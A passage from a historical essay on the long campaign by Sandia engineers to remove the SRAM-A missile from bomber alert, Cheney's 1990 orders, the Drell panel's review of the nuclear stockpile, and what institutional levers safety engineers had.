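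On 15 March, Irwin Welber, Sandia's president, took the problem a level higher, to Joseph Salgado, the Under Secretary of Energy. Salgado agreed that it was serious and said that someone should have briefed both Secretaries. But he said Wade was the right person to act, which sent the matter back to the official who had ignored Peurifoy's letter.

Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, who held Donald Cotter's old job as the Secretary of Defense's assistant for atomic energy. Stevens, whose history is the main source for these contacts, calls the letters evasive. He also points out that the two men had worked together on nuclear tests at Livermore, though that alone is little reason for suspicion. Wade was in a weak position because the Senate had not confirmed him and he would have had to challenge more senior Pentagon officials.

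### Gordon Moe's review

In mid-1988 the Energy Department hired Moe, then at the consulting company Pacific Sierra Research, to review how it managed weapon safety. By Stevens's account, the idea came from a quarrel inside the department. Ted Dobry, one of its safety officials, thought existing procedures were inadequate and wanted more numerical risk assessment, which Sandia's safety staff distrusted. Peurifoy became the review's technical adviser, Brodie its executive secretary and Stevens a consultant, so the panel was hardly independent of the people who had been asking for retrofits.

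Moe had worked on nuclear weapons at the White House in the early 1970s, but he recalled that nobody had told him about the problem then. When he first heard that the engineers could not predict what the old weapons would do in an accident, he asked Peurifoy whether it was true.

The SRAM-A was the panel's main example of bad management. Sandia had listed the warhead in Fowler's letter fourteen years earlier, and the responsible officials had neither fixed it nor formally accepted the risk. In July 1988 the panel warned that the potential for an accident would "remain unacceptably high" until officials resolved such issues. It recommended a safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council and wanted the Energy Department to chair the Council whenever it discussed safety. It also wanted serious disputes to reach the Council, with both Secretaries kept fully informed.

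Moe took these findings around both departments. The military "were not very pleasant", he said later, and nothing much happened.

Welber tried once more before he left Sandia in the spring of 1989. His staff drafted a letter to the Under Secretary about the government's failure to deal with the remaining safety problems. Welber softened the wording and addressed it to Wade instead, because he wanted to stay on good terms with the office that Sandia reported to. He got no answer. The stronger version might have done no better, since Salgado had already shown he would pass the matter down to Wade.

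Peurifoy was also thinking about who would be blamed if there was an accident. In March 1989 he had Sandia's lawyers examine whether the laboratory had warned the government clearly enough. They found that it had met its formal obligations and had also gone outside normal channels. The finding helped protect Sandia, but the missiles stayed on alert.

### Senator Glenn's visit

Senator John Glenn of Ohio, a former astronaut, was in New Mexico on political business and spent half a day at Sandia on 26 April 1989. Peurifoy had thirty minutes with him and used a photograph of the Grand Forks fire, a list of officials who had already heard the case, and Moe's study. Glenn asked what James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, thought about it. Peurifoy said Watkins didn't know. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins to a weapons plant in South Carolina and promised to bring it up.

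The Energy Department then rehired Moe to brief Watkins and the new Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend, but Sandia's executive vice president would not approve the trip. Sandia's new president, Al Narath, who had opposed the first retrofit proposal in 1974, wanted Peurifoy at a management meeting that day. After some discussion, Narath let Peurifoy attend the briefing.

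Moe remembered that Watkins saw at once how embarrassing an accident would be for the President, and said he would talk to Cheney the next day. The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy's safety report for 1989 supports the main point of this account, stating that both Secretaries were briefed on 13 July 1989. Cheney, the one official who could order the missiles off alert, had now heard the case, fourteen and a half years after Fowler's letter.

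Cheney left the missiles on the planes, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved new handling procedures that summer. According to *Nuclear missiles to stay on planes* (1990), a Washington Post story carried in Stars and Stripes, the Air Force now had to notify certain officers and the base fire department during alert exercises. It had also adopted a safer way of running bomber engines in maintenance checks. These changes were sensible, given how the Grand Forks fire had started.

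Watkins got the safety committee that Moe had recommended a year earlier. He later told the Washington Post that "faceless bureaucrats" at the Pentagon had fought it, and that Cheney deserved a lot of credit for approving it anyway.

### The report to the President

The two departments had to send the President a report on nuclear weapon safety every year. When Sandia's staff tried to include the SRAM-A in the report for 1988, they met what Stevens calls "a wall of resistance" from junior officers who worked for Barker and Wade. Officials in both departments told the Washington Post that the dispute delayed the report by more than three months. Watkins insisted on including the laboratories' concerns, according to the Roanoke Times (1990).

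He partly succeeded. In the finished report, dated September 1989, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy described the SRAM-A on alert as a shared safety concern. But in the summary they told the President that there were "no significant issues of disagreement" between them on safety, although they had just spent months arguing over whether to mention the missile. President Bush heard about the problem in January 1990, and Watkins said that Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had explained it to the President.

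The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy were blunter in their report for 1989. They disclosed that the Energy Department "can no longer verify" that certain older weapons met the Defense Department's own safety standards. The report also stated that rules and procedures could not fully make up for missing safety features in a warhead. The departments even wrote that removing the SRAM-A "is desired", but that no replacement was available. This treated a replacement as a condition for removal, although bombers could stand alert with other weapons. A catalogue dates what is probably the same report to 22 June 1990. If that is right, it reached the President two weeks after Cheney had taken the missiles off alert.

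### The argument over numbers

The new safety committee ordered a special study of the SRAM-A in late 1989. Barker, the committee's co-chairman, wrote the study's terms and required the analysts to put probabilities on the risks. The Energy Department had long held that this was impossible for hardware that behaves unpredictably in a fire. The department's representative on the group that reviewed the missile's safety had already written a minority opinion that the SRAM-A fell short of the standards, but it rested on engineering judgement and contained no figures. Stevens estimates that the Defense side could outvote the Energy side by five to one, and the Energy Department had no veto.

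Stevens saw the demand as an obstacle, and it did take time to meet, but Barker had a reasonable argument for it. Cheney had to weigh the risk of an accident against the military value of the missiles, and he couldn't judge from the word "unpredictable" how much readiness to give up. The Air Force had also made fires less likely, and it could get credit for that only if someone estimated the chance of a fire.

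The analysts used a fault tree, a method that Boeing had developed for the Air Force. They started with the event they wanted to avoid and worked backwards to the failures that could cause it. Where several failures all had to happen, they multiplied the probabilities, taking account of any link between the failures. Where any one of several routes was enough, they added the probabilities, as long as these were small.

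Some invented figures show where the difficulty lay. Suppose that the bomber force has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a serious fire on an alert aircraft, and that 1 in 10 such fires reaches a missile. The analysts must then multiply by the chance that a burning warhead detonates:

- if that chance is 1 in 100: 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 a year
- if it is 1 in 1,000,000: 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 a year

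The two answers differ by a factor of ten thousand, entirely because of the third figure, which Sandia said nobody could know. Fire records could improve the first two figures but not the third.

### May 1990

The directors of the three weapons laboratories had already raised safety problems before a House panel on 27 February 1990. On 3 May, Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and several colleagues wrote to Watkins that they had asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to look into the matter. Kidder reproduces the letter, which shows that Stevens is wrong to date the Drell panel from June.

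On 23 May, the Washington Post published the first of six articles by R. Jeffrey Smith on nuclear weapon safety. The Post's coverage dealt with the SRAM-A, faults in an artillery shell, and doubts about the warhead of the Navy's new Trident missile. Cheney, who was in Brussels that day, told reporters that the department acted whenever it doubted that a weapon met the safety standard, and that it had already solved the problem with the shells, according to Stars and Stripes (1990).

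The laboratory directors testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the same day, and all three said that the SRAM-A should come off alert. Narath put it mildly, saying "I personally would like to see the exposure reduced at this time" (*Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). John Nuckolls of Livermore told reporters that the odds of an accident involving the missiles were much less than one in 100. Those were the odds of an accident happening at all, which are easier to estimate than what the warhead would do in one.

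The Roanoke Times described the testimony as impromptu and reported that it seemed to surprise both departments. Senator James Exon, who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces, said any reasonable person would want the change made "with all haste". John Tuck, by then the Under Secretary of Energy, told the senators that the government was probably moving toward the change but should wait for the special study.

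The Pentagon refused the next day. Its spokesman, Pete Williams, said that the SRAM-A met all current safety standards and that it would be "unwise and premature" to act before the study was finished. He dismissed the directors' recommendation as personal opinion. One director had argued that better relations with the Soviet Union were a reason to reconsider keeping the missiles on aircraft, and Williams could fairly reply that this was not a scientific judgement. Stars and Stripes reported that an unnamed senior defence official called the directors' views "certainly not authoritative".

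The position was hard to defend in public because the heads of all three laboratories that designed the weapons had told senators, on the record, that this one should not be on alert. Fowler's earlier warning had gone to nineteen cleared recipients, and officials could answer it with studies.

### Cheney's two orders

Cheney met the directors after their testimony. On Friday 8 June he ordered the Air Force to take the SRAM-A off bombers on ground alert until the studies were complete. The bombers stayed on alert with cruise missiles and bombs. The Roanoke Times' *Cheney Grounds Missiles Plutonium-Hazard Study Ordered* (1990) quotes his statement, in which he said that the laboratories had begun new analyses and that he believed it was "prudent to take this action". He also mentioned additional information about the missile but did not say what it was.

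The same statement contained an assurance that the SRAM-A posed no safety hazards to the public. Taken literally, this left no reason for the order, but it let Cheney avoid admitting that the missiles had ever been dangerous while he reversed a policy his spokesman had defended fifteen days earlier. In 1974, Narath and Cook had similarly worried that fixing a weapon would look like an admission that it was unsafe.

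The order was temporary, so the argument continued. Moe still had trouble convincing some audiences, and in mid-June Stevens and another consultant compiled examples of earlier safety disputes for him to use. Stevens added a note on why honest, qualified people can judge the risk very differently from the same data.

The joint study came out in July. According to Stevens, it gave quantitative support, as Barker had required, to the Energy Department's minority opinion that the SRAM-A was not safe enough. Critics could have called the study a Sandia product because Sandia's probability specialists had carried out major parts of it, but it used the Air Force's method and followed the terms Barker had set.

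Stevens doesn't give the figures, and it is not obvious how the analysts dealt with the unknown number in the fault tree. They may have set an upper limit for it. If they could not defend a limit as low as one in a million, the missile would fail the test whatever the true value was. They would have had an easier time with plutonium. Conventional high explosive had gone off in six of the eight weapons at Palomares and Thule. Suppose that half of the warheads caught in a serious fire would do the same:

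- 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000 a year

With the same invented figures for fires, scattered plutonium is at least fifty times more likely than a nuclear detonation, and estimating that risk doesn't require knowing how a charred circuit board behaves.

The public argument in 1990 was also mostly about plutonium. The Los Angeles Times reported that the danger was almost certainly not a nuclear detonation, though scientists would not rule one out. Fowler's case in 1974, by contrast, had been about nuclear detonation. The SRAM-A lacked both insensitive high explosive and ENDS, so taking it off alert dealt with both problems, and people who disagreed about which was worse could support the same order.

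Cheney made the removal permanent in December. Stevens gives the date as 9 December, which was a Sunday. The order more likely came on Friday 7 December, and newspapers reported it that weekend.

### Competing explanations

Stevens credits the outcome to commitment, perseverance and knowledge of how the system really worked, helped by luck and a leak to the press. He calls it "nonsensical" to think that the laboratory directors brought it about. He has heard that they were caught unprepared and that Narath later complained of being "blindsided". A summary of a tribute to Peurifoy, published by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, gives a similar list: twelve years, more than 5,000 people briefed, two scientific reviews and one journalist's exposé.

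Cheney and Watkins had known about the SRAM-A's safety problems since July 1989. For more than ten months they responded with new procedures, a committee and a study. The missiles came off alert sixteen days after the Post's first article. Unless the unexplained "additional information" was important, the engineers' evidence had hardly changed in that time, and the obvious difference was that the public and the Senate now knew about the problems.

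Stevens has the order of events slightly wrong. He writes that the Post broke the story on 25 May, several days after the directors testified, but the Los Angeles Times credits the Post with reporting the dangers in its Wednesday edition, the day of the testimony. The corrected order makes the press look more important, because senators could have read the article before they questioned the directors. It may also explain why Narath felt blindsided. Stevens also names Roger Batzel as Livermore's witness, when it was Nuckolls.

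Stevens is too hard on the directors. They had raised safety concerns in the House in February, three months before the Post's series. Cheney's statement mentioned his talks with them and their new analyses, and a newspaper article alone would not have given him a technical reason to act. They spoke up late, and Narath had once taken the opposite position, but they gave a clear answer when senators asked them in public.

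The press coverage and the hearing may have brought Cheney's order forward by only a few weeks, or by much longer. The special study was due that summer, and its findings were unfavorable to the missile. If Cheney had waited, he might have issued the same order in July or August. He might also have found more reasons for delay, as officials had after most of the earlier studies.

Luck mattered most in April 1989. If Glenn had not come to Sandia, or had not been about to travel with Watkins, Peurifoy would have had to find another way past Wade's office. Peurifoy was prepared, with a photograph, a list of briefings and an outside review that he had helped to shape. But another route probably existed at some point in the fifteen years. Moe thought he would have reported the problem to his superiors if he had heard about it while he worked at the White House.

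The end of the Cold War made the decision much easier. By the spring of 1990 the Warsaw Pact was falling apart, and few people expected a Soviet attack that would catch American bombers on the ground. Taking the SRAM-A off alert therefore meant giving up far less than Fowler had asked the military to give up in 1974. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the Pentagon refused to remove the missiles on 24 May and agreed on 8 June, and the Soviet Union had not become noticeably friendlier in between.

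The SRAM-A would not have stayed on alert until 1998 even without Cheney's order of June 1990. As the Cold War ended, President Bush took all the bombers off alert in September 1991 and cancelled SRAM II, which the Los Angeles Times (1991) described as a $2.2 billion programme. Cheney's order therefore took the missile off alert about fifteen months earlier than it would otherwise have come off.

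## What did outside reviewers conclude, and did the changes last?

Cheney's orders dealt with one missile. In May 1990 the House Armed Services Committee recruited three physicists, who examined the whole stockpile and reported that December. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were Charles Townes of Berkeley, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster of the aerospace company TRW, who also headed the Defense Science Board, a group that advises the Pentagon. They asked how the government could strengthen its process for assuring safety, whether its safety criteria were appropriate, and whether the weapons met them. They assumed that the United States would keep nuclear weapons. Their findings on individual weapons were in a secret section.

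The panel reported that at the start of 1990, 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had ENDS and 25 per cent had insensitive high explosive. The 48 per cent without ENDS did not meet Walske's 1968 criteria, and would fall short until the government modernised or retired them. The panel also thought that taking the SRAM-A off alert was not enough, because the Air Force still held the missile in reserve. In a crisis, crews would load it back onto bombers under great stress, when an accident would be most dangerous.

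### Criticism of the safety process

Drell's panel was the third review in five years to complain about delay. In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark had found it "distressing" that the government identified ways to improve the stockpile in 1973 but began modifying weapons only in 1984. Clark's group proposed the Nuclear Weapons Council, and Moe's group proposed the Council's safety committee. Drell's panel approved of both bodies but thought more was needed.

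Much of the panel's criticism concerned who held which job. The Energy Department's top weapons post had gone more than three years without a permanent holder. By law, an active general or admiral had to fill the deputy post below it, and in 1990 the deputy was a one-star admiral. He chaired the safety committee, which included some two-star officers. The panel thought he could damage his career by opposing them, and wanted the deputy post opened to civilians. In the Pentagon, the assistant for atomic energy reported to the Secretary through three layers of management and had recently also taken on chemical and biological weapons.

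The panel also proposed that, in a dispute, anyone who wanted to field a weapon should have to prove it was safe, and that a lack of evidence that it was unsafe should not be enough. Sandia's engineers had argued this since 1974. No weapon could pass if the rule were applied literally, since nobody can fully confirm a risk as low as one in a million. The panel probably wanted a weaker rule, under which a gap in the data would count against a weapon and both Secretaries would be told about the gap before they approved anything.

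To find such gaps, the panel wanted each weapon to have a "red team" of people from both departments who had not worked on its design. The team could take unresolved disputes to the Secretaries. The panel also recommended creating an independent advisory committee that would report to both Secretaries, and giving the laboratory directors direct access to them on exceptional safety matters.

Its main technical recommendation was to put ENDS in every weapon. It also called for insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft, and found no technical reason for delay. The departments had shown they could act quickly earlier that year, when they repaired a serious fault in some artillery shells.

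ENDS would not remove every risk of an accidental nuclear detonation, because its strong links can't help if an impact detonates the explosive directly. Within the previous three years, faster computers had allowed the laboratories to model in three dimensions what happens inside a nuclear explosive once something sets it off, and the results showed that the risk was higher for some warheads than anyone had believed.

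### The Trident warhead

The panel worried most about a new weapon, the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. The W88 had ENDS but used conventional high explosive. Up to eight warheads sat in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, which burned a propellant that could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads.

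The Navy had chosen this design in 1983 to keep the missile's full range with eight warheads. Insensitive explosive would have required a modest cut in each warhead's yield, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A safer third-stage propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. These military losses were real but fairly small, and the panel expected arms control agreements to reduce the number of warheads on each missile anyway.

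The panel pointed out a much cheaper remedy for the loading problem: putting the missile in its tube first and attaching the warheads afterwards. The Navy adopted this procedure within months. In a study for the Navy, *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, Marsh (1993) concluded that the change dealt with most of the concerns about the W88. That is fair for accidents during loading, but the warhead itself was no safer in a fire or a road crash.

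### Kidder's report card

Several members of Congress asked for Ray Kidder, a senior physicist at Livermore, to check the panel's work. In July 1991 he graded 31 types of weapon by their safety features. He counted some versions of the same weapon separately and included some types that had already left service. The table uses his grades as he corrected them that December.

| Grade | Safety features | Types listed | Types he expected to remain |
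|---|---|---|---|
| A | ENDS, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit | 3 | 2 |
| B | ENDS and insensitive explosive | 7 | 6 |
| C | ENDS | 4 | 3 |
| C-plus | "Improved safety", not further defined | 2 | 0 |
| C-minus | Incomplete ENDS | 2 | 0 |
| D | None of these | 12 | 0 |
| Ungraded | An artillery shell of a different design | 1 | 0 |

The grades measure only a weapon's safety equipment. A bomb graded B on an alert bomber might be a greater hazard than a warhead graded D in a missile silo, because aircraft have far more accidents. An A requires a fire-resistant pit and a B does not, but Kidder did not put much weight on that difference. He thought tighter rules for aircraft were a better remedy than rebuilding bombs to add the pit.

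The Air Force also rejected the panel's advice on pits. According to Marsh, it replied in August 1991 that moving the bombs, taking them apart and rebuilding them would add more risk than the new pits would remove. This argument is better than most earlier ones against retrofits, because the work would have meant opening up the nuclear explosive itself.

Kidder thought the panel had overlooked the W76, an older Trident warhead. Like the W88, it combined conventional explosive with a propellant that could detonate, and the Navy had deployed far more W76s.

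### Would safer weapons need nuclear tests?

The grades mattered in the debate over whether the United States could stop testing nuclear weapons. In July 1990 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that the recent safety revelations underscored the importance of testing. A test ban would have to be delayed if making the stockpile safe required dozens of tests.

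ENDS was not the obstacle, since every type that Kidder expected to remain already had it. The tests would be for insensitive explosive, which requires what is practically a new nuclear design. He assumed an average of six tests for each type. On the existing retirement schedule, 13 types would still have a grade below B in 1995. If the government brought forward to 1995 the retirements it planned by 2000, only three would:

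- 13 types × 6 tests = 78, or about 80
- 3 types × 6 tests = 18, or about 20

Kidder thought the 20 tests could be cut to 10 with some economizing. His estimate of "10 to 20" therefore depends heavily on retiring warheads early, which eliminates the need for about 60 tests. In December 1991 he refined the estimate to 11 to 13 tests, with six to eight for upgrading the Minuteman III and Trident II warheads and five for replacing the W76.

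Marsh presents this as a disagreement with Drell's panel. In his summary table, he has the panel ruling out a test ban for the foreseeable future, but in his text he writes only that many people had interpreted its report that way. The panel assumed that testing would continue, and it wanted rival design teams to use tests in developing safer warheads. Kidder pointed out that it did not estimate the number of tests. The two reports differ more in their assumptions than in any calculation. Marsh himself favoured a comprehensive test ban and thought small gains in safety were a poor reason to endanger the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

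In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing and then allowed up to 15 tests for safety improvements before October 1996. According to Kidder's figures, this was enough to put insensitive explosive in all three remaining missile warheads. But the law allowed these tests only for warheads that would still be in the active stockpile, so a military service had to commit to deploying the safer version. President Clinton extended the moratorium, and the government carried out none of the 15 tests.

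### How much came from retirement?

Nearly all of the improvement in the stockpile after 1990 came from retiring old weapons. By the panel's figure, 52 of every 100 weapons had ENDS in early 1990. Retiring the other 48 would raise the share to 100 per cent without fitting a strong link to any weapon.

Kidder's lists support the same conclusion. Fourteen weapon types had a grade of D or C-minus, meaning they lacked full ENDS. He expected all fourteen to leave the stockpile rather than stay with new safety equipment. Of the eleven types he expected to remain, only the B61-7 had begun as an old bomb without ENDS. The retrofitted B28 and B53 were also due for retirement.

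The arms reductions that President Bush announced on 27 September 1991 led to the removal of only three of the fourteen types in Kidder's December list. The other eleven were already retired or being retired before the announcement. The three were two versions of the warhead for the Army's Lance missile and an artillery shell, and Kidder had already marked the shell in July as due for retirement. This is a count of types, so it could understate the effect of the announcement if those three were unusually numerous. Kidder thought the main effect was to speed up retirements that were already coming.

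Even so, some took much longer than he expected. The W62, a Minuteman warhead with a D grade, stayed on some missiles into the 2000s, and the Energy Department dismantled the last one in 2010.

The announcement did more for safety by changing operations. About 40 of the Air Force's 280 or so large bombers had been on alert at any time, and their weapons all went into storage. The Navy took its short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. These steps reduced the chance of an accident for both modern and old weapons. They also went further than Fowler's 1974 request, which covered only weapons that lacked modern protection.

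### The safety committee and the common standards

The changes to the institutions were less durable. In a 1991 joint policy statement, which Stevens reprints, Cheney and Watkins called the safety, security, control and effectiveness of nuclear weapons "of paramount importance". Drell's panel had asked for such a statement and a strategy for fixing the existing stockpile, but Stevens notes that the Secretaries supplied only the statement. It named no weapon and set no deadline. It also put effectiveness on the same level as safety, so it would have been little help to an official who had to choose between them.

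The Council's safety committee lasted less than five years. Drell's panel had warned that the committee's members were not independent of the people who built and operated the weapons, and that most were not nuclear weapons experts. Stevens says that, with the Pentagon's members in the majority, the committee handled its first two issues, the SRAM-A and the transport of weapons, on "party lines". Over time the departments sent increasingly junior people. Sandia's first adviser to the committee was its executive vice president, but by the end Sandia tended to send an employee who was living in Washington for other work.

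In early 1994 the Council considered merging the committee with its general standing committee for efficiency. Richard Hahn, one of the Energy Department's original members on the committee, wrote a dissent in January, arguing that the merger would gut the safety function. The merger went ahead in mid-year. Stevens agreed with Hahn and expected safety to lose out to more urgent business. The case for the merger was better than Stevens allows, since most of the weapons that had caused the trouble were leaving the stockpile and a committee of junior stand-ins offered little protection. The merged body still exists, at least in name. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020) lists a "Standing and Safety Committee" under the Council.

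The attempt to write common safety standards failed for a different reason. The military complained that it got no credit for preventing accidents, because the standards covered only how a weapon behaved after an accident. Brodie proposed standards in two parts, one for preventing accidents and one for limiting their consequences, so that strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. An old bomb with poor wiring might pass if it was kept in a remote bunker, but its owners would still need a plan to fix the wiring. This would have given the Air Force credit for its better fire-fighting, but it might also have let a weak weapon pass because of procedures that crews did not always follow.

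The proposal never reached a vote between the two departments. By early 1993 the Energy Department's side had split. Its headquarters and Sandia supported Brodie's approach, while Livermore, Los Alamos and the department's field offices wanted single standards that a weapon had to meet one by one. Some opponents said the two-part version would shut down the weapons complex. Stevens credits pressure from an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, with ending the deadlock. The Energy Department adopted two-part standards in 1995 and 1996. The Pentagon kept its own standards, which Stevens says had hardly changed since 1960.

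### The stockpile today

Every American nuclear weapon now very probably has ENDS. All eleven types that Kidder expected to remain had it in 1991, and the older ones have since gone. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* describes how the government partly refurbished existing warheads after the Cold War instead of designing new ones, so a type without ENDS has had little opportunity to enter the stockpile. Weaver mentioned the possibility that all current weapons had ENDS in 2014, but only as a supposition, when he asked what safety engineers would then have left to do.

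Three missile warheads still lack insensitive explosive, the same three that Kidder graded C. They are the W76 and W88 on the Navy's Trident missiles and the W78 on the Minuteman III. Refurbishing the W76 and W88 did not change the type of explosive, which Kidder thought would take nuclear tests. The NNSA, the Energy Department agency that now runs the weapons programme, plans to sustain the stockpile without such tests, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024). It plans to replace the W78 with a warhead derived from the W87, which already has insensitive explosive. In 1991, Kidder had suggested replacing the W78 with the W87 itself.

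The principle that two departments should each judge safety has survived. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order dated 5 August, lists it as an objective, along with upgrading safety, security and control whenever a weapon is refurbished. ENDS spread in much the same way in the 1970s and 1980s, and the approach still has the same limits. Weaver reports that the B61-12, the latest version of the B61 bomb, was to get new strong links and weak links, but that the B61-12 programme shelved more ambitious safety proposals because of the cost and time involved.

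Weaver notes that most participants at a 2012 workshop had little concern about the safety of existing warheads. Weaver was more concerned about the loss of institutional knowledge. The laboratories designed no new weapons between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, and many experienced people left. When engineers began to refurbish the W76, they had to find out why their predecessors had made their safety choices before they could make their own.

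## Which kinds of authority worked for the safety engineers?

At least some of the time, Sandia's safety engineers could withhold approval from a new weapon, investigate on their own, put dissent on record, reach senior officials and call in outsiders, but they could never order a change to a weapon in service. Withholding approval was their most dependable power, probably because other people then had to wait for them.

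### Withholding approval

Peurifoy's refusal to sign off on new weapons without enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) worked even on people he hadn't persuaded, because a military service couldn't get the bomb it wanted until it had satisfied him.

A Sandia engineer had held up a nuclear test in much the same way in 1967. The test, Project Gasbuggy, was an attempt to free natural gas in New Mexico with an underground nuclear explosion. Livermore wanted to disable a mechanical safety feature on the device before lowering it down the hole. Bob Reed, Sandia's voting member on the safety study group, objected, and Livermore had to postpone the test until it could disable the feature underground. According to Stevens, Livermore's test director attacked Reed personally and asked Jack Howard to remove him from safety groups, but Howard did not.

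Reed needed a superior who would protect him. The power to sign for weapons helped the safety engineers only if the person who held it agreed with them. If a manager who agreed with Cook and Narath had been director of weapon development in 1973, he could have signed for weapons without ENDS. Peurifoy's power to sign also gave him no control over a bomb once it had left the factory, as Sandia found when the Air Force wanted to bypass a safety device on the B61-5.

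### Investigating independently

Stanley Spray's group, which burned and crushed weapon parts, could not give designers orders. Spray said later that he had no authority "and did not want it". He thought designers listened because his group reported to upper management and not through the people whose work it criticised. He was also a colleague, not an outside consultant. He tried to explain each fault and its possible fixes well enough that the designers would no longer need him. He occasionally took a dispute to Howard, but this became rare.

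Stevens describes the 1968 reorganisation as giving the safety staff "a degree of independence" from the designers, but Howard was the vice president over both. This may have helped the safety staff, since a designer who ignored Spray knew they shared a boss.

From 1973 Peurifoy required ENDS in every new design, which gave designers another reason to listen and makes it hard to tell how much Spray's independence achieved by itself. The best evidence for Spray's view is the halt to W72 production, which came before Peurifoy became director.

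Spray gave the same briefing to the military, but it had much less effect on weapons already deployed. He remembered these audiences as mostly receptive, which suggests that persuading them was not the main problem. A Sandia designer who accepted the evidence could change a drawing, but a general still needed money, retrofit kits and perhaps new equipment in his aircraft. He also had to explain to his superiors why a weapon they relied on was unsafe.

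Stevens came to think that the best way to influence the Defense Department was to change the civilian agency's own operations first and encourage the military to copy them. That could work for transport, which both departments carried out. The civilian agency had no bombers on alert, so it could not set an example for handling them.

### Putting dissent on record

The groups that studied the safety of each weapon had to include minority views in their reports. Stevens counts about 50 minority opinions between 1960 and 1975, more than 90% of them from the only civilian in the group with a vote.

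In 1970 a group studying the Navy's Polaris missile worried that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the shields around the launch circuits and launch the missile. Two military organisations shared the concern but withdrew their support when the Navy proposed immediate measures. Richard Shay, the AEC's member, held out alone. With help from Sandia's metallurgists, he showed how easily someone could get through the shields, and he took his case to Carl Walske. The Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a pay rise.

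The minority opinion on the SRAM-A was harder to argue than Shay's dissent. Shay could demonstrate the fault he was worried about, but the SRAM-A dissenter could say only that nobody knew what the missile would do in a fire. Robert Barker responded by asking for probabilities. Both dissents depended heavily on the official who received them. Fowler's letter had the same weakness, because it put officials at risk of blame after an accident but set no deadline for their replies.

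### Reaching senior officials

Access to the right person could produce results within days. Walske ordered a special assessment as soon as Stevens warned him about the Safeguard missile, but Walske had written the safety limits himself.

Few officials had that kind of stake. Moe said the engineers needed "the right person who'd be feeling the heat", and they found one in Watkins. But even Watkins could only take the problem to Cheney, who left the missiles on alert for most of another year.

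### Calling in outsiders

The missiles came off alert soon after newspapers and senators took up the subject. The National Security Archive also concludes from Stevens's history that Congress and leaks to the press eventually forced the agencies to confront the issue.

Outsiders were effective partly because the weapons bureaucracy had little power over them. Moe thought Peurifoy and an ally at the Energy Department had chosen him for the 1988 review because no agency or general could easily sideline him. A senator was even harder to sideline. But outsiders depended on insiders to tell them where to look, and secrecy limited what they could learn. They also came late. By the time the press and the Senate took up the SRAM-A in May 1990, the Air Force had already modified or replaced the old bombs on its alert bombers.

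### What advocacy cost

Fowler kept his job after the 1974 letter, but Peurifoy wrote that Sandia, the AEC and the Defense Department had all "abused" him for it. Peurifoy himself received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Senator Glenn. The evidence for the rating is a note in his own papers, which doesn't prove that the briefing was the reason. His career had otherwise gone well, with a government award in 1977 and promotion to vice president in 1983. Narath, Sandia's president for most of 1989, later supported him for a national award. Peurifoy did not get it, and Narath wrote that his commitment to safety "had not made him many friends" among weapon physicists.

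Moe's career may have suffered the most. He was a vice president of Pacific Sierra Research, which did much of its business with the military. Stevens says that Moe's campaign against the SRAM-A apparently displeased people there. Moe left the firm, took a master's degree in artificial intelligence and worked in that field for two years. He then returned as an ordinary staff member.

Jim Ney, who had succeeded Stevens as head of nuclear safety, had to accept a demotion in 1991 to keep working in safety. Narath had given the new safety centre to Richard Schwoebel, a materials scientist with no experience of weapon development. The demotion probably wasn't a reprisal, since Narath was abolishing the whole layer of department managers at the time.

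Some people did well out of safety work. Shay got his pay rise, and Spray and Stevens won government awards. These three had worked through formal procedures or on new designs, while Fowler and Moe had told powerful people that weapons in service were unsafe. There are too few cases to establish a pattern, but an ambitious engineer could easily have concluded that criticizing weapons in service was riskier for a career.

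### Sandia's inquiry into itself

In March 1989, Sandia's lawyers conducted a review for Peurifoy of the laboratory's warnings, which was nicknamed "the Murder Board". Ney prepared the case using three weapons that a B-52 could carry. The B28FI represented designs from before 1968, the SRAM-A's W69 warhead represented designs from the years just after, and the W80 represented modern designs.

The lawyers cleared Sandia. Stevens, who took no part in the inquiry, says they cited the annual safety report to the President as an important example of Sandia's efforts outside normal channels. A fight later that year over putting the SRAM-A in that report weakened the example.

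Sandia's own lawyers were not neutral, but their finding is probably right within its limits. Sandia's formal duty was only to advise, and it could fully meet that duty for fifteen years while the weapon stayed on alert, because no official had a duty to decide on its advice.

### Why did it take so long?

Schlosser writes that the laboratories competed for work from the Defense Department and were reluctant to criticise their largest customer. Peurifoy complained that this customer "had no budget responsibility", since the civilian agency paid for the weapons. Dependence on the military helps to explain why Sandia's managers were cautious, but it explains the delay less well, because the weapons stayed where they were even after Sandia criticised the Defense Department in Fowler's letter and in hundreds of briefings.

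In June 1975 officials at the other laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, also warned the government in writing that "there may be a problem" with the safety of weapons in storage. Stevens points out that critics could have taken this as an admission of poor work. Their warning led to a major new study that took about two years.

Secrecy about accidents probably did more harm. Peurifoy said he hadn't known about many accidents because he had no access to the reports, and in the mid-1970s he learned that the armed services had stopped telling him about new ones. Secrecy also kept the public from pressuring the Pentagon. But it can't explain why officials who had seen the burned circuit boards and read the list of weapons still did nothing.

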